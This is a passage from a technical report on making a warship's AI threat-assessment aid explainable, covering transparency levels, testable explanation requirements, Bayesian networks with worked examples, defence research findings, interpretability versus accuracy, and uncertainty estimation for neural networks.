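*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarised later work in the same line of research on what officers look at when they judge an aircraft. The participants were US Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. Between them they used 18 kinds of information, but most used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its identification signal, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close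 it was to an airway, and its radar emissions.

The warship's aid uses all of these as inputs except origin. If it gives great weight to an easterly bearing, it may be using bearing as a proxy for origin, which officers consider first.

The participants seemed to form an early idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at and keep it. The researchers found no sign that anyone switched to another type when the data conflicted, and in about 36% of such cases people explained the conflicting data in a way that fit their first idea. Asking users what they want to see won't reveal this habit. Liebhaber and Feher recommended showing the evidence for and against in separate panels, with bars showing the strength of each item. They also specified that the display must list the same information the algorithm uses, an early version of a faithfulness requirement.

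Officers said that a threat level should appear as High, Medium or Low, because a number implied more precision than anyone had. But 0.75 and 0.95 might then both appear as "High". The warship's display could show the word first and the number on request, and testers would need the number in any case.

Both studies concern one navy and aids with hand-written logic. They are good sources of questions to ask a new crew, but officers' preferences are weak evidence about which display leads to better decisions.

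### Three levels of transparency

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model helps a team organize the answers for display. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014 for people who supervise robots or intelligent software. The model has one level for each part of situation awareness: perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the aim is for the operator to understand the software's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process".

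Level 1 covers what the system is doing. For track 27, the display might show that the aid is ranking 14 unidentified aircraft, that it last updated this track four seconds ago, and that the receiver for detecting military radars is not working.

Level 2 covers the reasons for the system's assessment. The display might list three pieces of evidence that the aircraft is hostile (an approach at 480 knots, a position outside the airway and no reply to the identification signal) and one piece of evidence against it (a steady altitude). It should not list "no military radar detected" as evidence against, because the broken receiver could not have detected one. The officer can catch that mistake only if the level 1 information is also on the screen.

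Level 3 covers the system's predictions and their uncertainty. If track 27 is 26 miles away and keeps its course and speed, it will be 10 miles away in two minutes. The display might add that the track has a 0.94 probability of being hostile, that a correct identification reply would cut this to 0.40, and that the training recordings contained few similar aircraft. The aid as first described produces only the probability, so its makers would have to add the forecast and the warning. Finding gaps like this before anyone builds the software is one of the main benefits of working through the levels.

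Uncertainty should appear at other levels as well as level 3. The National Academies committee distinguishes doubt about the data, about what they mean, about what will happen and about whether a chosen action will succeed. A single figure of 0.94 doesn't show which of these is the problem, and the remedy depends on which it is. The crew can deal with an old radar reading by taking another one, but a new reading will do little about a shortage of similar aircraft in the training data.

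Researchers disagree about how much of this information to show on screen during combat. The committee expects people under time pressure to rely mainly on a live picture of the system's state, with fuller explanations improving their understanding for next time. Others argue that crews will be too busy even for the live picture, and would move most of this material into training, briefings and reviews. Experiments on the model's levels, covered in a later section, have given partial answers. Given the warship's time budget, levels 1 and 3 should probably be one line each, with only the few strongest reasons from level 2.

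### Source, depth and scope

The three levels help a team decide what to put on a display, but not whether a given type of model can supply it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) classifies explanations along three dimensions to help match the need to the technique.

Source is where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, in terms a person can understand. Printing all 3,151 numbers in the small neural network from the first section would expose that process, but it would be useless because a person couldn't interpret them. The alternative, which they call post-hoc rationalisation, is built by observing the system from outside. It may match every output anyone has checked and still be wrong about others, and the user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation is on the screen.

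Depth is how far back an explanation traces the causes of the system's output. A shallow explanation names the inputs that mattered, such as altitude and bearing. A deeper one describes how the system used them, for example that altitude raises the probability only below 5,000 feet. The deepest, a "model" explanation, also covers how the system came to work that way, perhaps because the training recordings contained no low-flying civilian aircraft.

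Scope is how much the explanation covers. A justification explains one decision or a group of them, while a teaching explanation describes how the system behaves more generally, such as how much higher track 27 would have to fly before it dropped down the list, or which other aircraft the aid would treat the same way.

The team can use these terms to add a technical column to its table of users. The air warfare officer needs a justification that names the main inputs. The tester needs teaching explanations that show how the aid uses those inputs. The investigator needs an introspective explanation at the deepest level. Sheh and Monteath count forensic work among the most demanding uses, and they advise "extreme caution" in forensic work with techniques that cannot readily supply such an explanation.

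They are more relaxed about everyday users, arguing that when someone asks a service robot about a surprising action, a plausible explanation that the person will accept may be better than the true one. That would be dangerous on the warship because the officer uses the stated reasons to choose what to check, so the officer's explanation has to be faithful, though it can be short.

The next step is to compare needs with techniques. The methods commonly applied to neural networks explain one decision at a time, after the fact, by identifying the inputs that influenced it. This may be enough for the officer if tests show that the explanations are faithful. Some methods use the network's internal workings and get closer to an introspective explanation, but they do not guarantee that the explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through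 a series of yes-or-no questions, can in principle provide every combination of source, depth and scope. Sheh and Monteath wrote before large language models came into wide use, but the three dimensions also apply to these models.

Even a decision tree can be unreadable if its inputs are badly chosen. Suppose the danger sign is that an aircraft could reach the ship within three minutes. At 500 knots, that means within 25 miles, at 400 knots within 20, and at 300 knots within 15. A tree that compares only one input at a time with a fixed number has to approximate this rule with a long series of separate tests on speed and distance. Sheh and Monteath describe the same problem using a diagonal line on a graph, and judge the resulting rules to be as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights. The makers could avoid this by giving the tree "time to reach the ship" as an input.

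If the team writes down the investigator's needs before the makers choose a model, it can ask for a readable one, or at least require them to keep the training records. If it waits until the model is finished, some of those records may no longer exist.

### Four requirements in place of one

The team can now replace "the system shall be explainable" with requirements that the aid can pass or fail. The four requirements below are for the air warfare officer on watch, who is deciding what to advise the captain about an unidentified aircraft.

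| Aspect | Requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | When the officer selects a track, the panel shows its threat level, the three inputs that most raise the probability, the one that most lowers it, their current readings and any sensor that is not working | Every item present and correct for 200 out of 200 recorded tracks, including 20 with a sensor switched off |
| Response time | The panel appears quickly, and the officer can take it in within the time budget | On screen within 1 second in 990 of 1,000 selections with 100 tracks on the display; 18 of 20 officers can state the main reason within 10 seconds |
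| Faithfulness | The first reason listed is the input with the greatest effect on the probability | True for at least 475 of 500 recorded tracks, and for at least 45 of 50 in each of ten aircraft types |
| Effect on decisions | The panel helps officers to reject wrong outputs without making them reject correct ones | In a simulator, officers with the panel overrule wrong outputs at least 15 percentage points more often, and correct ones no more than 5 points more often |

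These pass marks are examples, and a real programme would set its own based on its time budget and the harm an error could do. The pass mark for the content requirement is a perfect score because that requirement only covers whether the software displays what it should.

To test faithfulness, engineers take a recorded track, replace one input at a time with a value typical of civilian flights, and rerun the aid after each change. If changing the bearing lowers the probability most but the panel lists the missing identification reply first, the aid fails on that track. Marking each aircraft type separately stops a good average from hiding poor explanations for helicopters. However, changing one input at a time can miss the combined effect of two inputs and can produce a combination of values that no real aircraft could have.

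Leue and colleagues would set a stricter standard. They want explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and to measurably improve the user's understanding. Their examples are a smart coffee machine and a traffic junction. They concede that a completely correct model of the surroundings is a problem. For the warship, that model would have to include the intentions of foreign pilots, so it is more realistic to require a measured error rate.

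The requirement on decisions is the most expensive to test. Suppose 40 officers each judge 20 simulated tracks, ten with the panel and ten without, and the aid is wrong about four tracks in each set of ten. That gives 160 wrong outputs in each condition. If officers overruled about half of them either way, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 11 percentage points, so meeting a 5-point pass mark would be weak evidence that the panel had any effect. The simulated aid is also wrong far more often than a real one should be, which may make officers unusually suspicious. But at an error rate of 2%, the testers would need 8,000 tracks in each condition to get 160 errors.

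The first three requirements are easier to check, but an aid could meet all three without helping anyone. An officer may read a complete, prompt and faithful panel and still follow the aid when it is wrong, so the team needs the fourth requirement as well. It also needs separate requirements for the captain, legal adviser, tester and investigator.

### Secrecy, proprietary models and overload

Some users aren't allowed to see the true explanation. Suppose the main reason for track 27's high number is an intelligence report that the air warfare officer is not cleared to read. If the panel leaves it out and lists the next reason first, the explanation is unfaithful. The panel could instead show "restricted report: large effect" and name someone on board who may read it. Even this label reveals that somebody has a source on the aircraft, which might matter if officers from an allied navy are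 in the room. The National Academies committee found that nobody knew how withholding reasons affects the people who use a system.

A manufacturer may also refuse to reveal its model or training data. The faithfulness test doesn't require the weights, but the buyer must be allowed to run the aid repeatedly with altered inputs, and the contract should say so. This approach is compatible with British policy. The government text quoted in *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, a discussion tool made with the defence ministry's science laboratory, accepts an audit of either a system or its outputs if the audit satisfies those who are accountable. An investigator who needs to know why training produced a fault would still need the training records. The manufacturer could deposit these with a third party, which would release them after an accident.

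Even without secrecy, there would be too much to show. Liebhaber and Feher write that a typical operations room of their time had more than 20 consoles and up to eight display formats, yet crews still wrote critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad. A common solution is to layer the explanation, with a short version on the screen and more on request. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* applies this idea to six uses of AI in aviation, and the Australian team's research system also explains its recommendations on demand.

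Layering works only if people ask for the next layer, and an officer who already believes the aid has little reason to. The officers Rummel interviewed also strongly disliked entering things by hand. The warship's panel should therefore automatically show the strongest evidence against its estimate and leave the supporting detail for the second layer.

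## Bayesian networks as readable decision logic

Instead of hand-written rules or an unreadable neural network, the makers of the warship's aid could use a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on each other and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems* (2026) defines it as a graph plus a set of conditional probabilities. Arrows in the graph run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of conditional probabilities, which shows how likely each of its values is for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

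A Bayesian network is interpretable because a trained person can read both its graph and its tables. A Bayesian neural network is not, because it attaches probabilities to a neural network's weights, which remain just as hard to read. Simple if-then rules are also readable, but they treat the consequence of each sign as certain. Most of the evidence a warship's crew has about an unknown aircraft is only suggestive, and a Bayesian network can weight it accordingly.

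### One aircraft and three pieces of evidence

Suppose that 2% of the unidentified aircraft in the patrol area are hostile. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds that a newly detected aircraft is hostile are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Statisticians call this starting point the prior. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication for each piece of evidence:

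$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not hostile})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not.

Track 27 has not answered the ship's identification signal. If 90% of hostile aircraft stay silent and 9% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 10. The aircraft is also descending towards the ship, as 60% of hostile aircraft and 15% of the others do, which gives a ratio of 4. Finally, it is outside the airway, like 90% of hostile aircraft and 30% of the others, for a ratio of 3. (All these figures are invented.) The sum is:

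$$0.0204 \times 10 \times 4 \times 3 \approx 2.45$$

Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them back into a probability, and 2.45/3.45 is 71%.

Counting aircraft gives the same answer. Out of 5,000 unidentified aircraft, 100 are hostile, and about 49 of those would show all three signs. About 20 of the other 4,900 would too. So about 49 of the 69 aircraft that show the same signs as track 27 are hostile.

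### Weights that an operator can add up

Few people can multiply likelihood ratios in their heads while watching a radar screen. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the statistician I. J. Good popularized the result as "weight of evidence". *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives Good's definition as the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before it. In the table below, a factor of ten is worth 10 points, a factor of two is worth about 3, and a total of zero means even odds.

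| Line on the display | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Running total | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | −16.9 | −16.9 | 2% |
| No reply to identification signal | 10 | +10.0 | −6.9 | 17% |
| Descending towards the ship | 4 | +6.0 | −0.9 | 45% |
| Outside the airway | 3 | +4.8 | +3.9 | 71% |

The weights are a better guide to what mattered than the changes in probability. In this table the missing reply raises the probability by 15 percentage points and leaving the airway raises it by 26, even though the missing reply is much stronger evidence. If the software took the same items in reverse order, the weights would stay the same, but leaving the airway would add 4 points and the missing reply 51.

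Evidence in the aircraft's favour gets a negative weight. If track 27 were inside the airway, that line would read −8.5. US Navy officers told researchers that they preferred words to exact numbers, and the weights can also be shown as words. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step scale from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour". It also suggests letting users scale each weight up or down according to how important they judge the evidence to be. An officer who knows that the ship's interrogator is broken should set the weight of the missing reply to zero. A partial discount is harder to justify, because the total then no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

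### Questions the crew can put to the model

An officer who wants to know which evidence mattered most can look for the largest weight, or remove one line at a time and see how the probability changes. Removing only the line for the missing reply lowers the probability from 71% to 20%. Removing only the descent lowers it to 38%, and removing only the airway, to 45%.

An officer can use the same table to see why track 27 ranks above track 31. If the only difference between the two aircraft is that track 31 is inside the airway, the airway line accounts for the whole gap of about 13 points. If track 27 has moved up the list in the last minute, the software can show which line changed.

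A captain is more likely to ask what would show that the estimate is wrong. Since 10% of hostile aircraft and 91% of other aircraft answer the identification signal, a late reply would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 and cut the probability from 71% to 3%. An engineer could get a figure like this from a neural network by changing an input and rerunning the network. With a Bayesian network, the engineer can also trace the figure to two entries in a table and ask who entered them.

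The crew can also use the model to decide what to check next. Suppose that 10% of hostile aircraft and 80% of the others answer a radio call. An answer would then lower the probability to 23%, and silence would raise it to 92%. Alternatively, the crew could listen for a military radar, which they would detect on 30% of hostile aircraft and 2% of the others. A detection would raise the probability to 97%, but most of the time they would hear nothing, which would lower it only to 64%.

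The two checks can be compared by their mutual information, the average amount by which each reduces uncertainty. An even chance counts as one bit of uncertainty. The radio call reduces uncertainty by about 0.34 bits and listening for a radar by about 0.09, so the crew should make the call first, even though a radar detection would be more alarming. McAnally, Davey and colleagues found in *Inference in the Wild* that Australian fighter pilots searched for information in roughly this way. The pilots' choices reduced uncertainty faster than a random order would have, and were measurably worse than the best possible order only in the first three steps.

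Investigators can use the same network to work back from an outcome to its likely causes, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls diagnostic reasoning. McAnally and colleagues illustrate it with a car that won't start. The chances of a flat battery and of an empty tank each rise from 5% to 47%. If the fuel gauge then shows fuel, the chance of a flat battery rises to 83%, although nobody has checked the battery.

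### How a missing arrow or a wrong prior misleads

Multiplying the three ratios for track 27 assumes that each sign is equally common with or without the other signs, both among hostile aircraft and among the others. A model that assumes this about all its evidence is called a naive Bayes model. The assumption is doubtful here because many of the harmless aircraft that don't reply are small private planes and helicopters, which seldom use the airways.

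Suppose 75% of harmless silent aircraft are outside the airway, compared with 90% of hostile ones. Once the crew know that track 27 is silent, its position outside the airway multiplies the odds that it is hostile by only 1.2. The odds become 0.0204 × 10 × 4 × 1.2, or 0.98, and the probability is 49% instead of 71%.

A Bayesian network stores this dependency as an arrow from the identification reply to the aircraft's position, with a larger table for position:

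| Is the aircraft hostile? | Did it reply? | Probability that it is outside the airway |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
| No | Yes | 26% |
| No | No | 75% |

The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. A full list of probabilities for four yes-or-no variables needs 15 separate numbers. The arrow structure reduces that to seven in the naive model of track 27, or nine with the extra arrow.

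Both versions of the aid would give the officer the same three reasons, and both explanations would be faithful. The error is a missing arrow in the network diagram, which the display doesn't show. A reviewer with the diagram and some knowledge of light aircraft might notice the omission, but an operator with ten seconds almost certainly would not.

The arrow also makes the weights harder to present. When two pieces of evidence depend on each other, the weight of the later one is conditional on the earlier one:

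$$\text{weight(silent and outside)} = \text{weight(silent)} + \text{weight(outside, given silent)}$$

If the display lists the missing reply before the airway, their weights are 10.0 and 0.8. In the opposite order, the airway gets 4.8 and the missing reply 6.0. The total is 10.8 either way, but how much each finding contributed depends on the order. The makers could combine them on one line ("no reply and outside the airway: +10.8"), which is less detailed but does not depend on an arbitrary order.

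An outdated prior can do even more damage. Suppose the ship moves to busy peacetime waters where only 0.1% of unidentified aircraft are hostile. With the original three ratios, the probability for track 27 should now be 11%, but the screen will still show 71% if nobody updates the prior. Among 100,000 unidentified aircraft in these waters, about 49 hostile and 405 harmless aircraft would show all three signs.

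People easily neglect the prior. In the Australian study, pilots received background information, such as the stage of the war and the current threat level, before they saw any evidence about the aircraft. In 53% of trials, they did not change their estimate in response. The warship's display should therefore show the prior on its own line, along with who set it and when.

### Where the probabilities come from

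Engineers can estimate some of the probabilities by counting. Recordings of thousands of civil flights would show how often harmless aircraft fail to reply. But a navy might have records of only ten attacks. If all ten attackers stayed silent, counting would put the probability that a hostile aircraft replies at zero. A single reply would then reduce the probability of hostility to zero, and no other evidence could raise it. An enemy who learned this could defeat the aid with a false reply.

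The usual remedy is to blend the counts with expert opinion. Suppose an expert believes that 90% of hostile aircraft stay silent, and the engineers count that opinion as 20 imaginary aircraft, 18 of them silent. If seven of the ten real aircraft were silent, the combined estimate is 25 out of 30, or 83%. The choice of 20 is a judgement, so the team should record it.

Experts find it hard to state such probabilities. Carr (2008), in *Investigating the applicability of Bayesian networks to the analysis of military intelligence*, tested 31 serving officers on a scenario based on events between 1967 and the outbreak of the Arab-Israeli war in 1973. Each officer supplied probabilities one at a time, and Carr entered them in that officer's own network. Carr compared each network's estimate of the probability that Egypt and Syria intended to attack with the officer's direct estimate. The direct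 estimates ranged from 83 percentage points below the network's estimate to 53 above it. Officers tended to estimate too low after one or two warning signs and too high as more arrived.

Carr attributes this to dependencies between the signs. Mobilised reserves and massed troops may both indicate an attack, but a planned exercise would also produce both, so the two reports together are weaker evidence of an attack than they seem. The comparison measures only whether officers were consistent with their own stated beliefs, so it doesn't show whether those beliefs were right about 1973.

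The form of the question also affected the answers. Some of the 31 officers inverted their likelihood ratios, so that signs they considered threatening lowered the calculated probability of attack. None of a separate group of six people with intelligence experience made this mistake, though the group was small. Conditional probabilities ("if they intend to attack, how likely is it that they mobilise?") took longest to collect but prompted the fewest questions. Asking officers to rank the sources by importance was quicker, but the rankings seldom matched those implied by their own probabilities. A navy that builds its aid from interviews should ask for conditional probabilities and calculate the ratios itself.

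Language models are a newer source of probabilities for Bayesian networks. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) reports that combining a language model's estimates with data gave better probabilities than data alone. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a method that also builds the diagram for each new case and asks a language model for the probabilities directly. This could save weeks of interviews, but it makes the probability tables in a military decision aid harder to explain. If an auditor asks why a figure is 90%, an officer can give a reason based on experience, but a language model may invent one.

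A variable's probability table grows quickly as modellers add arrows leading to it. A variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. At a minute per row, an expert would need about 17 hours to fill in the larger table. Modellers often ask about a few combinations and interpolate the rest, but interpolation assumes that the parents act more or less separately, so it may discard the dependencies the arrows were meant to capture. Exact updating can also become too slow for combat use in densely connected networks. In a network of several hundred variables, a person can read any single table but cannot keep all of them in mind.

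### What defence researchers have tested

The Australian pilot study is one of the closest to the warship's problem. McAnally and colleagues interviewed two F/A-18 pilots, drew a network of the evidence the pilots used to identify aircraft, and had them agree on its probabilities. Then 19 pilots made 2,960 judgements in simulated encounters. They chose one source of information at a time and, after each, stated how likely the aircraft was to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

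The network agreed only moderately with the pilots, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping the same diagram but estimating its probabilities from the pilots' judgements reduced the mismatch by about two-thirds. A far simpler network did best, with a score of 0.86. Besides accounting for differences between pilots, it used only the identification signal, the group's behaviour and where the group came from. The two experts had described more complex reasoning than the pilots seemed to use in the simulator.

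The case for an aid is stronger in the encounters where pilots disagreed. In one encounter, two pilots had the same information available, but one finished 90% sure the aircraft was friendly and the other 90% sure it was hostile. The network built from the interviews gave a high probability that it was friendly. But the scenarios had no true answer, so the study cannot show whether the network or the pilots would be right more often.

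*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), written for Australia's defence science agency, examines the warship's task of evaluating threats. Hammond works through a small network in which a reader can check every step by hand. An aircraft has a 90% chance of being capable of an attack, a capable aircraft has a 70% chance of hostile intent, and the resulting overall probability of a threat is 66.1%.

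Hammond objects that a Bayesian network cannot distinguish total ignorance from equal probabilities. An output of 50% might reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Hammond prefers evidential networks, which can leave some belief unassigned. If a switched-on fire-control radar indicates a weapon launch with 70% to 90% confidence, such a network assigns 0.7 to a launch and 0.1 to no launch, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. The mathematics is harder, and Hammond demonstrated the method on worked examples, not on recorded engagements. A list of evidence weights meets part of the objection, because an officer can see whether 50% came from several large weights that cancel out or from an almost empty list. However, the list does not show how well founded the probabilities in the network's tables are.

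The largest test in this group comes from intelligence analysis. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes software called BARD, which helps a small team build a Bayesian network together and write a report from it. The US intelligence community's research agency funded the work. Twenty-five teams using BARD and 58 individuals using ordinary office software, 256 people in all, solved three problems over five weeks. The BARD teams scored between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals, a very large difference.

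The networks may explain only part of the BARD users' results, since those users also had teammates, training and report templates. The problems stated all the necessary probabilities, so the experiment did not test the step of supplying them, which had troubled Carr's officers. The paper compares the software to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly whether or not they are accurate.

Force planners have used larger networks with less testing. *Using causal models to evaluate Force Generation options* (Shine, Knoll and Cao, 2021) describes a 64-variable model of how the Australian Army might rotate its units between training, readiness and rest. About 25 organisations and experts supplied the probabilities, usually by choosing phrases such as "very likely", which the researchers later turned into numbers. The researchers averaged conflicting answers and checked how much the largest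 disagreements affected the results. They report that the model distinguished between the options and identified the critical factors. However, they could not publish the results and had no formal way to validate the diagram.

*Using causal models to manage the cyber threat to C2 agility* (Barnett, Smith and Whittington, 2014) describes a British project that built a causal model to show a commander how a cyber attack could affect a mission. The project demonstrated the model on a scenario about clearing roadside bombs. The demonstration was similarly limited, because it showed that the software could trace such effects but not that commanders made better decisions with it.

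### Neural networks underneath

A Bayesian network takes values such as "outside the airway" as inputs and can't process images directly. A hybrid design uses a neural network to turn sensor data, such as an image's pixels, into these values and a Bayesian network to combine them with other evidence. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) surveys a wider family of designs that join neural networks to explicit rules and knowledge.

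Suppose the warship has a camera whose neural network labels 80% of hostile aircraft and 10% of non-hostile aircraft "fighter". A "fighter" label then has a likelihood ratio of 8. It would raise track 27's corrected probability from 49% to 89%, and the display would show a new line, "camera: fighter, +9.0".

The line shows how much the label counted, but not what in the image produced it. It might have been the shape of the wings, or a patch of haze that happened to appear in many training pictures of fighters. The Bayesian network can't explain which, because it receives only the label. Methods that highlight influential parts of an image can offer an explanation, but they produce it after the fact, and it may not reflect how the classifier reached the label.

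The neural network can also make the readable calculation wrong. If it has learned to label anything low over the water "fighter", the camera line and the descent line are partly the same evidence, and the total counts it twice. No arrow in the Bayesian network shows this overlap, because nobody knows about it. Similarly, treating five frames from one camera as independent would multiply the odds by 8 five times, a factor of 32,768, when the five may contain hardly more information than one. The ratio of 8 came from tests in particular weather and against particular aircraft, and may be wrong in other conditions.

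Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, built a layered system of this sort for a combat aircraft, using belief functions in place of a Bayesian network. Four trained classifiers estimate which of eight types an aircraft belongs to from short stretches of its flight. The system merges their outputs and, when they conflict, moves belief to a group of types instead of choosing one. Readable rules then combine the type with the aircraft's behaviour to label it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The system identified type correctly 88% of the time and intent 93%. The team generated its own data because public data was lacking, so these figures do not show how the system would handle real pilots trying to deceive it.

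Designers can make more of the reasoning readable by having the neural network output smaller, recognisable features. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) does this for skin cancer, extracting visual concepts from a photograph and showing their weights of evidence for and against each diagnosis. For an aircraft, the concepts might be "swept wings" or "missiles under the wing", which an officer with binoculars could check.

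However, the labels may not match the evidence the model used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined concept bottleneck models, which must reason through named concepts, on a standard set of bird photographs. Classifiers that received only people's descriptions of each photograph identified the species about 37% of the time, while published models report more than 70%. Noise in the descriptions explains some of the gap, but much of the extra information came from elsewhere in the image. In some models, scores for wing and tail features depended on the bird's head. In another, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the score. Similarly, if a military display showed an officer the label "missiles under the wing", the label might be a guess based on the aircraft's nose.

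### Whether readable models are less accurate

A navy might accept all this and still prefer an opaque aid because it makes fewer mistakes. The evidence that opaque models are more accurate depends heavily on the type of data.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that forcing an image model to predict through readable concepts often lowers its accuracy, and that some designers recover the accuracy by adding neurons that bypass the concepts, which removes much of the readability. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) measured this effect in models that judged sheep's pain from photographs. On a score that corrects for lucky guesses, a model that passed its decision through eight facial signs scored 0.52, while two less constrained models scored 0.58 and 0.61. The differences were about as large as the variation between test runs.

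Language models show a similar trade-off. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights set to zero. The parts that carried out simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, which made them easier to trace. Making the weights sparser reduced ability, though larger models lost less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, says that such training needs much more computing power and that readability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The models in Maven's assistants are probably far larger.

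For data in tables, the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models is small and sometimes absent. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested a model that shows how much each training example contributed to a prediction. It was 82.9% accurate on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested a model that fits a simple weighted sum to each case. It trailed a leading opaque model by 1.1 percentage points over 386 comparisons.

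Both results make readable methods look a little better than they are, because each method relies on an opaque model in the background. Eisenberg and colleagues use one to choose similar past cases and to supply the values that the weighted sum must match. They acknowledge that the visible weights do not explain how the inputs affect which cases are chosen. On the warship, the officer would see that height counted heavily for track 27, but not why the software had compared the track with those particular flights.

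The kind of readable model matters as well. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several on the same data. On one dataset, the best opaque method scored 0.94 out of 1, while a basic weighted sum scored 0.48, a decision tree 0.84 and the paper's own readable network 0.88. Testing only the weighted sum would greatly overstate how much performance is lost by using a readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable methods, including naive Bayes, on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks. A navy therefore can't choose the best method from a published ranking.

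Earlier reviews were also divided. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a small margin, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. None of these benchmarks involves an enemy who changes tactics.

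The warship's aid works mostly from tabular data such as speed, height and position, so its makers should not assume that a readable version would be much less accurate. They should build both versions and compare them on the same tracks, with separate scores for each type of aircraft. Even a small gap in accuracy may matter. If the opaque aid is wrong 2% of the time and the readable one is 1.1 percentage points less accurate, the readable one makes 55% more mistakes. The navy would then have to judge whether officers who can see the reasons for the aid's output would catch enough of those extra mistakes.

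## Uncertainty estimates from Bayesian and other methods

If a navy chooses an opaque model such as a neural network for the warship's aid, several methods can still estimate how sure the model is of each output. These estimates give some indication of how far to trust an output, but they don't explain why the model produced it. For example, a method might put track 27's probability at 94% with very little uncertainty, and the officer still wouldn't know whether that number was based on the bearing.

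### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network stores each weight as a single number, say 0.7. A Bayesian neural network stores a distribution instead, such as a bell curve centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its makers start with a wide distribution for every weight, and Bayes' rule narrows it as the training data favour some values over others. The prediction is an average over every possible setting of the weights, in which the settings that fit the data best count for most:

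$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here $x$ is the data on the new aircraft, $y$ is the answer (hostile or not), $D$ is the training data and $w$ is one complete set of weights. Sets of weights that fit the training data equally well give much the same answer if that data includes many similar aircraft, but may disagree if it includes none.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a useful network. Even the small one with 3,151 adjustable numbers would need an integral over 3,151 dimensions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review the usual approximations:

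| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Gives each weight its own bell curve and trains the centre and width of each | Doubles the numbers to train, to 6,302 for the small network |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Moves at random through possible settings of the weights, spending longest among those that fit well | Very slow, though closest to the true distribution |
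| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off a random selection of units, repeats the prediction many times and measures the spread | Too confident about inputs far from the training data |
| Laplace approximation | Fits a bell curve around the weights of a finished network, often in the last layer only | The last-layer version ignores uncertainty in all the earlier layers |

Very different sets of weights can fit the same recordings. Most of the approximations that need less computation cover only weights close to one set, so they miss much of the disagreement that the full average would include.

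### Ensembles

The practical alternative to approximate Bayesian methods is an ensemble. Engineers train several ordinary networks, usually five, from different random starting weights and average their outputs. Each network tends to settle on a different solution. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles, which involve no explicit Bayesian calculation, have consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian networks in benchmarks.

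An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computing to train and run as a single network, and five times the storage. That hardly matters for the small threat-ranking network, but it would for a large language model. Some ensembles reduce these demands by sharing most of their weights between members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared one of these with a full ensemble, dropout and a single network on small photographs, and the full ensemble did best on every benchmark. Yet on the most heavily corrupted photographs, even the full ensemble was right only 57.5% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 21 percentage points.

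Part of the advantage of ensembles may also come from comparing them with badly adjusted single networks. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites one finding that ensembles withstand changed conditions better than any single Bayesian method, and another that they are not necessarily better calibrated than their members. A navy should therefore compare a five-network ensemble with one carefully adjusted network before paying for the ensemble.

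### Ambiguous evidence and unfamiliar aircraft

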